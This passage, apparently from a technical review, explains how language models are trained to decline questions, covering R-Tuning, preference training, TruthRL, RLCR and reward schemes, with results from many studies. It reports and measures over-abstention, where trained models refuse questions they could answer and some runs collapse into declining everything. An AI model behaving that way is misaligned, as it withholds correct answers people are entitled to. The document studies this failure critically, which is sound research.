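A right answer can even lower the total. A model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 declined questions earns 6.80 points for accuracy and 1.56 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.36 in all. If it answers one of the declined questions correctly, its accuracy rises to 69%. But its 22 wrong answers are now a larger share of the 31 questions it didn't get right, so its total falls to 8.35. The effect is tiny, but a fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid it.

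### What developers aim for and report

OpenAI's rule that no answer is better than a wrong one is consistent with any penalty above zero for a wrong answer, so it can't determine whether GPT-5.5 is cautious enough. The model's results on AA-Omniscience are better than declining every question only if that penalty is below about 1.5 points.

The companies' own measurements are hard to compare. Anthropic's "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same penalty as the Omniscience Index. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI measured errors in ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual mistakes. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news article, gives the results from the model's system card. GPT-5.5's claims were correct 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but the number of factual errors in replies fell by only 3%. Longer replies with more claims could explain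 the difference. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations weren't representative of ordinary use. Neither figure shows how often the model declined to answer.

Engadget noted that Google's launch results for Gemini 4 Carbon included a test for "unsupported claims". Such a test can catch errors in replies that a short-answer benchmark wouldn't cover, but it doesn't measure the choice between answering and declining.

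### Errors inside longer answers

A model asked for one date can give it or decline, but a model asked to explain a legal case can write several paragraphs that are mostly right and include one invented detail. To leave out only that detail, it would have to assess each claim separately as it writes.

A model can apply a strict confidence threshold to each claim and still give many answers that contain an error. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, and errors are independent. Every claim clears a 90% threshold, but the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about four in ten such answers would contain at least one false claim.

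HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, tests longer conversations of this kind. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions after each one.

Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated less often than Claude without search (53.8%) but more often with it (38.2%). These percentages aren't comparable with AA-Omniscience's hallucination rates, because those leave out correct answers.

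The researchers checked whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. On the research questions, web search cut Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%. Its rate of content errors, where the source didn't support what the model wrote, fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search removed most of the invented sources but left many invented details, and a real citation can make those details look more trustworthy.

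Reasoning for longer generally reduced hallucinations, but adding more didn't always reduce them further. The extra reasoning led models to write longer, more detailed answers, with more claims that could be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model.

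## R-Tuning, or teaching "I don't know" by example

A developer can get a model to decline more often by fine-tuning it on examples of declining. Kang and colleagues' experiments show that such examples teach a model when to decline only if they are paired with questions it can't answer, so the developer first has to identify those questions. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) proposed a simple way to identify them, which researchers still use as a baseline.

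R-Tuning starts with a set of questions and reference answers, and has the base model answer each question once. It labels a question certain if the model's answer matches the reference, and uncertain otherwise. It then adds "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" after every reference answer, followed by "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on all the examples.

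One training question asks which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. If the base model answers "Bulgaria", the training example is "Bulgaria" followed by "I am sure". If it answers "Romania", the example still gives "Bulgaria" but ends with "I am unsure". After training, the model answers a new question and then completes the words "I am" with "sure" or "unsure". A system that uses the model can withhold every answer marked as unsure.

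R-Tuning still trains the model on true answers it didn't know, which Schulman warned about, but marks those answers as doubtful. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing them with phrases such as "It is impossible to know", much as Gekhman and colleagues used "I don't know". They preferred to keep the answers, because replacing them discards correct training data and leaves the model no way to give an answer and also say how certain it is.

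### Results on small Llama models

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters and Meta's first LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and used nine datasets. The main tests used ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. For each, they trained the models on some topics and tested them on both those topics and new ones.

The R-Tuning paper measured average precision, which ranks a model's answers by confidence. For each right answer, it calculates the share of right answers among all answers ranked at least as high, then averages these shares. If a model gives four answers and only the third in the ranking is wrong, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average is 0.92. The average falls to 0.64 if the wrong answer ranks first, even though the model is 75% accurate in both cases.

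R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the gains were uneven. On ParaRel topics from the training set, the gains were under half a point for all three models. On the other three tests, the 13-billion-parameter model gained 10 to 17 points. The smallest model scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than random guessing among four options. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so a gain doesn't prove that its confidence has become more informative.

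The version with replaced answers shows the tradeoff more directly because the model declines to answer. These are approximate results per 100 questions for the largest model. The last column gives the error penalty above which the model that declines scores higher.

| Questions | Ordinary fine-tuning: right / wrong | Replaced answers: right / wrong / declined | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, training topics | 67 / 33 | 38 / 6 / 56 | 1.0 |
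| ParaRel, new topics | 42 / 58 | 23 / 7 / 70 | 0.4 |
| MMLU, training topics | 43 / 57 | 24 / 18 / 57 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, new topics | 51 / 49 | 33 / 16 / 52 | 0.6 |

On the training topics of ParaRel, the model lost as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested standard R-Tuning on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented creature called Leogoteo lives. The largest model refused 96% to 98% of them, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. But these sets, like the factual questions in Shi and colleagues' tests, had no answerable questions, so the results don't show whether the model also refuses questions it could answer.

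### Where to draw the line between known and unknown

A single answer is an unreliable test of what a model knows, because a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) and *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore sampled ten answers to each question. Both trained chat versions of Llama 2 on TriviaQA questions, but they set very different cut-offs for counting a question as known, so they could treat the same question in opposite ways.

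Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 3 of 10 samples:

| Method | Rule for "known" | What the model learns to reply |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | The model's one answer is right | The reference answer, marked sure or unsure depending on that one answer |
| Yang and colleagues, main cut-off | At least 1 of 10 right | One of its own three correct answers |
| Yang and colleagues, one example per sample | Judged separately for each sample | The answer in three examples, a refusal in seven |
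| Cheng and colleagues | All 10 right | A refusal |

A cut-off is a confidence threshold t, so it implies an error penalty of L = t/(1 − t). A cut-off of 1 in 10 implies a penalty of 0.11 points. Requiring all ten answers to be right implies an unlimited penalty, since no chance of error is acceptable. For a model that is right 30% of the time, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the penalty is below 0.43, so the correct label depends on the use.

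Even ten samples leave some noise. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly gets it right ten times in a row only 60% of the time, so Cheng and colleagues' rule would label such questions unknown 40% of the time. Under the lower cut-off, a question the model gets right only 3% of the time has a 26% chance of counting as known.

### Measuring over-abstention

To find out whether training had made a model too cautious, Yang and colleagues compared its replies with those of the original model. Of the questions the original model answered correctly, let r be their total number and d_r the number that the trained model declines. Of the questions the original model did not answer correctly, let d_w be the number that the trained model declines and w the number it answers wrongly. Then

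$$\text{over-conservatism} = \frac{d_r}{r}, \qquad \text{prudence} = \frac{d_w}{d_w + w}.$$

The honesty score is the average of prudence and 1 minus over-conservatism. A model that always declines gets 1 on both measures, so its honesty score is 50%. A model that never declines also scores 50%.

These are their results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TriviaQA, in percent:

| Training | Prudence | Over-conservatism | Honesty | Accuracy |
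|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| None, but the prompt permits declining | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| True answers to every question | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |
| Refusals below the cut-off of 1 in 10 | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| The same, with confidence stated in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| One example per sample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

With the main cut-off, training made the model more prudent and less over-conservative than a prompt did. Training also barely affected other tasks. GPT-4 rated replies to general requests, such as summarising and creative writing, on a scale of 1 to 10. The original model averaged 8.62, and the version with the highest honesty score averaged 8.56.

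The honesty score doesn't show how many questions each rate applies to. Out of every 100 questions, the original model answered about 74 correctly. The version with the highest honesty score declined about 12 of those (an over-conservatism of 15.9%) and at most 18 of the others (a prudence of 67.7%), so it avoided at most three wrong answers for every two right ones it withheld.

Cheng and colleagues found much more over-abstention, as their stricter cut-off would suggest. After supervised fine-tuning on their data, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave wrong answers to only 6% of the test questions. The original model had reliably known the answers to 45.1% of the questions, getting them right ten times out of ten, but the fine-tuned model declined to answer about 43% of these, or 19.2% of the whole test.

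### Preference training as a repair

To reduce this over-abstention, Cheng and colleagues added preference training. They fine-tuned the model on half of their data, then sampled its answers to the other half. They marked correct answers as preferred over refusals for known questions, and refusals as preferred over wrong answers for unknown ones. Because they based these preferences on correctness, human raters' dislike of doubt could not affect them.

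The table gives results per 100 TriviaQA questions. "Declined, unknown" means the model declined a question labeled "unknown". The last column combines wrong answers with refusals of known questions.

| Method | Right | Declined, unknown | Wrong, or declined but known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 33.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6 | 46.2 | 25.3 |
| Direct preference optimization | 39.3 | 38.6 | 22.1 |
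| Best of ten replies, chosen by a reward model | 38.4 | 40.6 | 21.0 |

Direct preference optimization recovered about 11 right answers per 100 questions, but the model also declined about 8 fewer questions whose answers it didn't know. Preference training can therefore correct a model that declines too often, if the preferred answers depend on what that model knows.

Cheng and colleagues add the first two columns to get a "truthful rate". One weakness is that a question the original model gets right nine times out of ten counts as unknown, so declining it counts as a success. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, 75.4% of the questions were unknown by this rule. A model that declined every question would therefore have a truthful rate of 75.4%, while the best model they trained reached 72.3%.

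Wen and colleagues report another partial remedy, found by Brahman and colleagues. Fully fine-tuned models refused too often and lost some general abilities. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, reduced both problems.

### Labels that go stale

All these methods test what a model knows before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes much of the over-abstention to this change. In its experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct was fine-tuned only on examples it already answered with high accuracy and certainty. The model's accuracy then rose on 69% of the MMLU questions it had previously answered correctly less than half the time. Its accuracy on some of those questions may still fall below the cut-off, but where it rises above, the training data still labels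 the question as one to decline.

The ParaRel results from Zhang and colleagues suggest how large the effect can be. On the training topics, their largest base model answered 41.5% of the test questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 66.5%, but the version trained with replaced answers attempted only 44%, close to the base model's accuracy. It declined the other 56%, while the ordinary version got only 33.5% wrong, so the ordinary version must have correctly answered at least 22 of every 100 questions that the other declined. Some of this difference may have come from the true answers that the replacement removed from training, so stale labels may not account for all of it.

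Training a model on labels made for a different model makes it decline more questions it could answer. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on labels made for Mistral 7B, it declined 28% of the test questions even though it could answer them. The figure was 36% with labels made for Baichuan2 7B and 19% with labels made for Llama 2 itself. The borrowed sets also contained many refusals, which would make any model more cautious. Still, a developer who retrains or updates a model can't safely reuse the old labels.

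### Does the ability transfer to new subjects?

Zhang and colleagues call declining a "meta-skill", meaning a model can learn it on some tasks and apply it to others. They trained models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval, where R-Tuning again had higher average precision than ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found transfer too. They wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which Llama 2 could not have known. Their version with one example per sample scored 86% for prudence on these questions, and only 9% for over-conservatism on 1,000 questions the model could be expected to know.

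Wen and colleagues contrast this with a finding in the appendix of *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) that fine-tuning models to abstain did not generalise well across subjects or models. That paper argues more generally that methods which need a separate set of training questions may work poorly on other kinds of knowledge, and proposes having several models check each other's answers instead.

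The experiments that support transfer also suggest that it has limits. The over-conservatism of Yang and colleagues' version with one example per sample rose from 16% to 24% on questions from Google searches. When the smallest model that Zhang and colleagues trained with replaced answers gave an answer, it was right 83% of the time on ParaRel's training topics but 44% of the time on the new ones. It declined 59% of the new questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only slightly higher than the 39% achieved by an ordinary version that answered them all. The largest model did far better on the same new topics, with 76% of its answers right, against 42% for its ordinary version.

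Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. Average precision, like AUROC, doesn't depend on how many answers a model withholds, so a model can score well on a new subject and still decline far too many or too few questions. Questions about made-up things are also a weak test of transfer. On one such set, a prompt alone made Llama 2 decline 92%, and Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning raised this only to 98%.

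A recent result for a related method also points to weak transfer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left the model Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate component to decide which of its answers to release. They trained and calibrated the component on TriviaQA and tested it with confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. On TriviaQA, it released more answers than a filter based on the original model's confidence (31% instead of 20%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23%). On Natural Questions, it also beat the filter but scored lower than it would have by declining every question.

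### R-Tuning as a baseline today

The LLaMA and Llama 2 models in these experiments are far behind current ones, but researchers still compare new methods with R-Tuning. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), a study of models that answer using retrieved documents, chose R-Tuning because so many other researchers use it.

R-Tuning fares poorly in a comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tested each model on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. The tuned models answered between 15% and 74% of the questions, depending on the model and the test. A model that answers fewer questions can make fewer errors without being any better at choosing which ones to answer, so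 the researchers compared methods at the same number of questions answered.

The simplest alternative to R-Tuning was the original model with a filter and no added training. For each question, the filter samples ten more answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread. It then withholds the answers to the questions with the widest spread. On average across the nine combinations of model and test, 29.0% of the answers R-Tuning gave were wrong, compared with 23.6% for the filter, which had the lower error rate in all nine. A filter that needs less computation, which predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right, averaged 24.8%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' new method, which trains for accuracy before filtering, averaged 20.9%.

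This reverses one of the original claims for R-Tuning. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling questions by how much ten sampled answers varied, without using the reference answers. In all 12 comparisons, models trained on those labels beat ordinarily fine-tuned models whose agreement across ten answers was measured at test time. The researchers concluded that learning about uncertainty during training worked better than measuring it afterwards.

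Differences in set-up may explain some of the reversal. The 2026 comparison used the standard version of R-Tuning but trained it for four passes through the data instead of one. Its training examples contained no reasoning, while the models it was compared with reasoned before answering. Four passes over true answers the model didn't know might also have made its other answers worse, as happened in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues and by Dang and colleagues. R-Tuning's higher error rate could therefore come from worse answers as well as poor choices about when to decline.

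Once training is finished, R-Tuning needs only one answer per question, which gives it a practical advantage over the filter that samples answers. But its labels take a lot of work to make and, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out, they apply to only one version of the model. Newer methods based on reinforcement learning avoid this by scoring the answers and refusals the model produces during training.

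## TruthRL, or paying for "I don't know" in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for an error, so declining earns more on average whenever the model is less than 50% likely to be right. The method needs no list of questions the model can't answer, because it scores whatever the model produces during training.

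TruthRL uses GRPO, which compares each reward with the average of its group. For the same group of 2 right answers, 3 wrong ones and 3 replies of "I don't know", the average reward is now (2 − 3)/8, or −0.125.

| Reply | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +1.125 | +2.250 |
| Wrong | 3 | −1 | −0.875 | −2.625 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.375 |

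Under the right-or-wrong reward, each "I don't know" in this group had an advantage of −0.25. Now it is positive, so training makes declining more likely. With R right and W wrong answers in a group of G, and an error penalty of L, the advantage of declining is

$$A_{\text{decline}} = \frac{L\,W - R}{G},$$

which is positive when the share of right answers among the attempts is below L/(1 + L). Training therefore applies the ordinary confidence threshold, but estimates the model's chance of being right from a handful of attempts.

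Wei and colleagues say that any group with an abstention and at least one right answer penalises abstaining. The example is an exception, because its wrong answers outnumber its right ones.

The change matters most for questions the model has almost no chance of getting right. If seven answers in a group of eight give a wrong birthday and the other is "I don't know", a right-or-wrong reward scores all eight the same, so the model learns nothing from them. With the three-valued reward, the abstention has an advantage of +0.875.

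### Results against a right-or-wrong reward

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested them on CRAG, on Natural Questions, and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. In half the tests the models also received retrieved documents. These are averages over the four sets, per 100 questions:

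| Model | Documents | Before training: right / wrong | Right-or-wrong reward: right / wrong | TruthRL: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama | Yes | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen | No | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen | Yes | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

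Models trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave the most right answers and almost never declined to answer, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments. TruthRL produced 6 to 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions but 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher for any error penalty above about 0.3. It still answered too often on MuSiQue, the hardest set, where both models gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones, with or without documents.

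Wei and colleagues attribute the extra abstentions to the model recognising the limits of its knowledge, not to excessive caution. Their main evidence comes from hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL declined 84.5% of them, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all wrongly. But a model that declined every question would have scored 100% on this set.

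Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who also reran R-Tuning, later trained three models with TruthRL. They then took the questions each trained model declined and checked how the model had answered them before training. On average, 84.3% of those earlier answers were wrong, so the models had previously answered about one in six of the declined questions correctly. The researchers also tested a filter that needs no training. It samples ten answers to each question and declines the questions whose answers vary most. It did equally well, at 84.6%. When both methods answered the same number of questions, TruthRL made fewer errors, but only because training had also improved its answers.

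### Changing the reward for declining

With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a reward of a for declining puts the threshold at (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama on CRAG, with documents:

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

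TruthRL concludes that a reward of zero for declining to answer gives the best balance. But it judges all three models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of zero trains for. A confidence threshold of 75% corresponds to an error penalty of 3. At that penalty, the bottom model scores about 3 and the middle one about −2, so the best reward for declining depends on how much harm an error does.

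Changing the reward for declining also doesn't reliably change how often a model answers. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models with the same three reward values, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and test. In the ninth, increasing the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0.5 raised the share from 38% to 46%. They gave the models no documents, which may explain some of the difference from the original results.

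In other experiments, a small change in the reward had a large effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
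|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At the lowest reward, neither model declined any questions. The threshold was 25%, which blind guessing among four options already reaches. Granite's behaviour changed abruptly between the second and third rows, where the threshold passed its average accuracy before training, 46.8%. Qwen started at 67.5%, above every threshold in the table, and became cautious only gradually. The test set had about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be noise.

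### A model that never says "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model produces. On MATH, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers, Granite declined 0.03% of the time before training, even though the prompt allowed it. At that rate, eight replies per problem would include an abstention on only about one problem in 400. After reinforcement learning alone, Granite never declined, though its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

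Jha and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning, replacing a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". Random labels can't teach a model which questions to decline, as Kang and colleagues had found, but they make it abstain sometimes, and reinforcement learning can then teach it when to do so. The resulting model got 35% of the MATH problems right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%.

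Jha and colleagues compare this with the untrained model and report that it halved errors and lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the fine-tuned version gave 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems and only 8 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, it is the better choice only when an error loses almost 4 points or more. It was right on 57% of the problems it answered, while the version without fine-tuning was right on 66% of all the problems. The fine-tuning made the model able to abstain but seems to have made it worse at mathematics.

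Fine-tuning Granite on labels based on what it had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, worked even less well on MATH, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues blame the share of abstentions in that training set, about 60%, and suggest 20–30% instead. On the medical questions, the same kind of fine-tuning kept the model answering. It declined only 4% to 8% of them at every reward for abstaining they tried up to 0.1, even though at 0.1 the threshold of 55% was above its accuracy. A model's average accuracy is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to when it will stop answering.

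### When the penalty exceeds the break-even point

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) proposes setting the training penalty for a wrong answer by the harm the error would do, perhaps 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident. A model that could judge each question separately would still answer the ones it was nearly sure of.

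Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether training produces such a model. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. Answering everything therefore breaks even with declining everything at a penalty of

$$L^* = \frac{0.701}{0.299} \approx 2.34.$$

They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties below and above this point, then tested it on 500 new problems. Before training, it had declined to answer 2% of these problems.

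| Penalty | Relative to break-even | Threshold | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | One quarter | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | Four fifths | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | Five quarters | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | Four times | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the lower penalties, it kept answering most of the problems where its earlier success rate was below the threshold. Training had changed the model's overall willingness to answer, but had barely taught it to distinguish the problems it could solve from those it couldn't.

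In the run at a penalty of 2.93, the model started with too low an accuracy for the penalty but kept answering because it was also getting better at mathematics. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the questions it answered had passed the 75% that the penalty required. Selective declining doesn't explain the improvement, because accuracy rose similarly at the lowest penalty, where the model declined almost no questions. At a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs, short of the required 90%, before the model stopped answering.

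Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improving answers and a growing habit of taking the safe option. They tested the idea more directly on logic puzzles, where the safe option was to claim without proof that a conclusion followed from given rules. One scheme rewarded the riskier answer only if a checker accepted its supporting work. Another rewarded it at random, with the same average reward at the start. Below break-even, five of nine runs with the checker kept giving the riskier answer, while all nine matching runs with random rewards collapsed to the safe option. The mathematics experiment had no random-reward control, and only one run at each of the two middle penalties.

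### How one question changes the others

A model doesn't store a separate decision for each problem. The same weights produce all its replies, so an update computed on one problem also changes how likely it is to answer others. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the size of this effect for small steps. Let h be the chance that the model answers problem i, and p its chance of being right when it does. Applied to abstention, the average push from that problem's group of G replies is

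$$P_i = (G-1)\,h_i(1-h_i)\,\bigl[\,p_i-(1-p_i)L\,\bigr].$$

The square bracket is the average score for answering. If it is positive, the push is towards answering. The effect on any other problem j is then

$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta \sum_i P_i\,\langle \nabla x_i, \nabla x_j\rangle,$$

where x is the logarithm of the odds of answering and η is the learning rate. The last factor measures how far the two decisions depend on the same weights in the same way. If it were zero for different problems, each problem would settle on its own side of the threshold. If it is equally large for all of them, every problem moves with the average.

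Suppose the model solves half the problems every time and the other half 40% of the time, for an average of 70%. With a penalty of 9.38 for a wrong answer, answering an easy problem earns 1 point and answering a hard one loses 5.2 on average, so one hard problem pushes the model towards declining about as strongly as five easy ones push it towards answering. A model that declined only the hard half would earn 50 points per 100 problems. But if training shifts the decisions on all problems together, the model ends up declining everything and scores zero.

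In the logic puzzles, an update on one class of puzzle shifted the model's decision whether to answer about as much on the other class as on the same class. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't measure this overlap for mathematics, where the model also reasons before deciding whether to answer. The formula is therefore a plausible explanation of the GSM8K collapse, and it would predict the observed loss of problems the model had always solved.

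The factor h(1 − h) also explains why a collapsed model stays collapsed. As the chance of answering approaches zero, so does the push. When all eight replies are "I don't know", they have equal rewards and the model doesn't change.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model gives little protection. The smaller its weight, the further training can move the model. In these runs the weight was 0.001 and the average reward difference was about −2.1 at the highest error penalty, so the odds of answering end up at practically zero. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the drift penalty permits collapse more readily than a penalty on changes to the model's parameters.

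### Training that avoids the collapse

A trainer who needs a high penalty could begin with a low one. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a reward that clearly favors the riskier answer, then making it harsher once the model's success rate is high enough. On the harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way still gave the honest but riskier answer at least 67% of the time in three runs. A model trained on the harsher reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. They haven't tested the schedule on abstention, and it can't help if the model never becomes accurate enough for the final penalty.

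Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change what training maximises instead. They give 1 point for success, c for a safe fallback such as declining, and 0 for an error, which puts the threshold at c. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics in the ordinary way with c at 0.4, it ended up declining every training problem. Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward on each question with

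$$(1-c)\ln p_S + c\ln(1-p_E),$$

where p_S is the chance of a right answer and p_E the chance of a wrong one. The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers disappear, so the rarer they become, the more strongly each one counts. The same model, trained this way, got 21% of the problems right and declined 58%.

To keep the model trying, GracefulRL tolerates some bad guesses, as the formula shows. Suppose the model is right a fraction s of the time when it answers a question, and can change only how often it answers. The formula's value is highest when the model answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − s), or always if s is at least c. With c at 0.8 and s at 0.1, the model should answer 22% of the time and be wrong in 20% of all attempts. Under Chow's rule, it would decline every time.

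Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five values of c at once, each paired with its own instruction in the prompt, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, switching from the first of these instructions to the last cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. With the most cautious instruction, the model must have declined at least 73% of the problems.

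### What a trainer has to monitor

The average reward, which every training run records, can make training appear successful during a collapse. In the GSM8K runs with the highest penalty, answering at the starting accuracy averaged about −2.1 points per problem and declining every problem scored zero, so the average reward rises as the model stops answering.

Accuracy on the questions the model answers gives an earlier warning. If it is below the threshold L/(1 + L) and isn't rising quickly, training on average pushes the model towards declining every question. Accuracy has to be measured on the current model, since the run at a penalty of 2.93 started below its threshold and recovered. It also has to be reported with the share of questions answered. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a model that answers only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right gives far fewer correct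 answers than one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

A trainer also needs a set of questions that the model reliably answered before training, to count how many it declines afterward. In the run that recovered, Bottman and Oblomkov found that the model declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of those it had solved more often. This difference suggests some selectivity, but the model showed none at the highest penalty.

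Both measurements can change on subjects outside the training data. Wei and colleagues tested Llama models on GSM8K's math problems after training them only on CRAG's factual questions. The TruthRL version declined 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. A version trained by R-Tuning declined 91.3%. Testing it only on CRAG would not have revealed this, because it declined only between a fifth and a third of the questions there.

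GracefulRL's transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to general questions, was encouraging but incomplete. Arora and colleagues tested their model on AbstentionBench and measured F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it declined with the share of its abstentions that were correct. F1 rose from 0.472 with a bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one, so the instruction still worked outside mathematics. Alibaba's own 4-billion-parameter assistant scored 0.590. But unanswerable questions are often easy to recognize, and Tulu 3 improved on the same benchmark while still answering nearly every factual question it was unsure of.

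## RLCR, and setting the cut-off after training

TruthRL builds a confidence threshold into the model, so a developer who wants a different threshold has to train another model. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which trains a model to answer every question and state the probability that its answer is right. Whoever runs the model can then choose a cut-off and replace any answer whose stated probability is below it with "I don't know".

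### Why accurate confidence earns the most

Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2 .$$

A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one nothing, as in ordinary training, but the model also loses the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

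$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2 ,$$

which is highest when q equals p. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a birthday. Stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, stating 0 earns nothing, and stating 1 loses 0.4.

When the model's stated confidence is accurate, its average reward is p², so it also does best by giving its most likely answer. A date with a 30% chance of being correct earns 0.09 on average, and one with a 20% chance earns 0.04.

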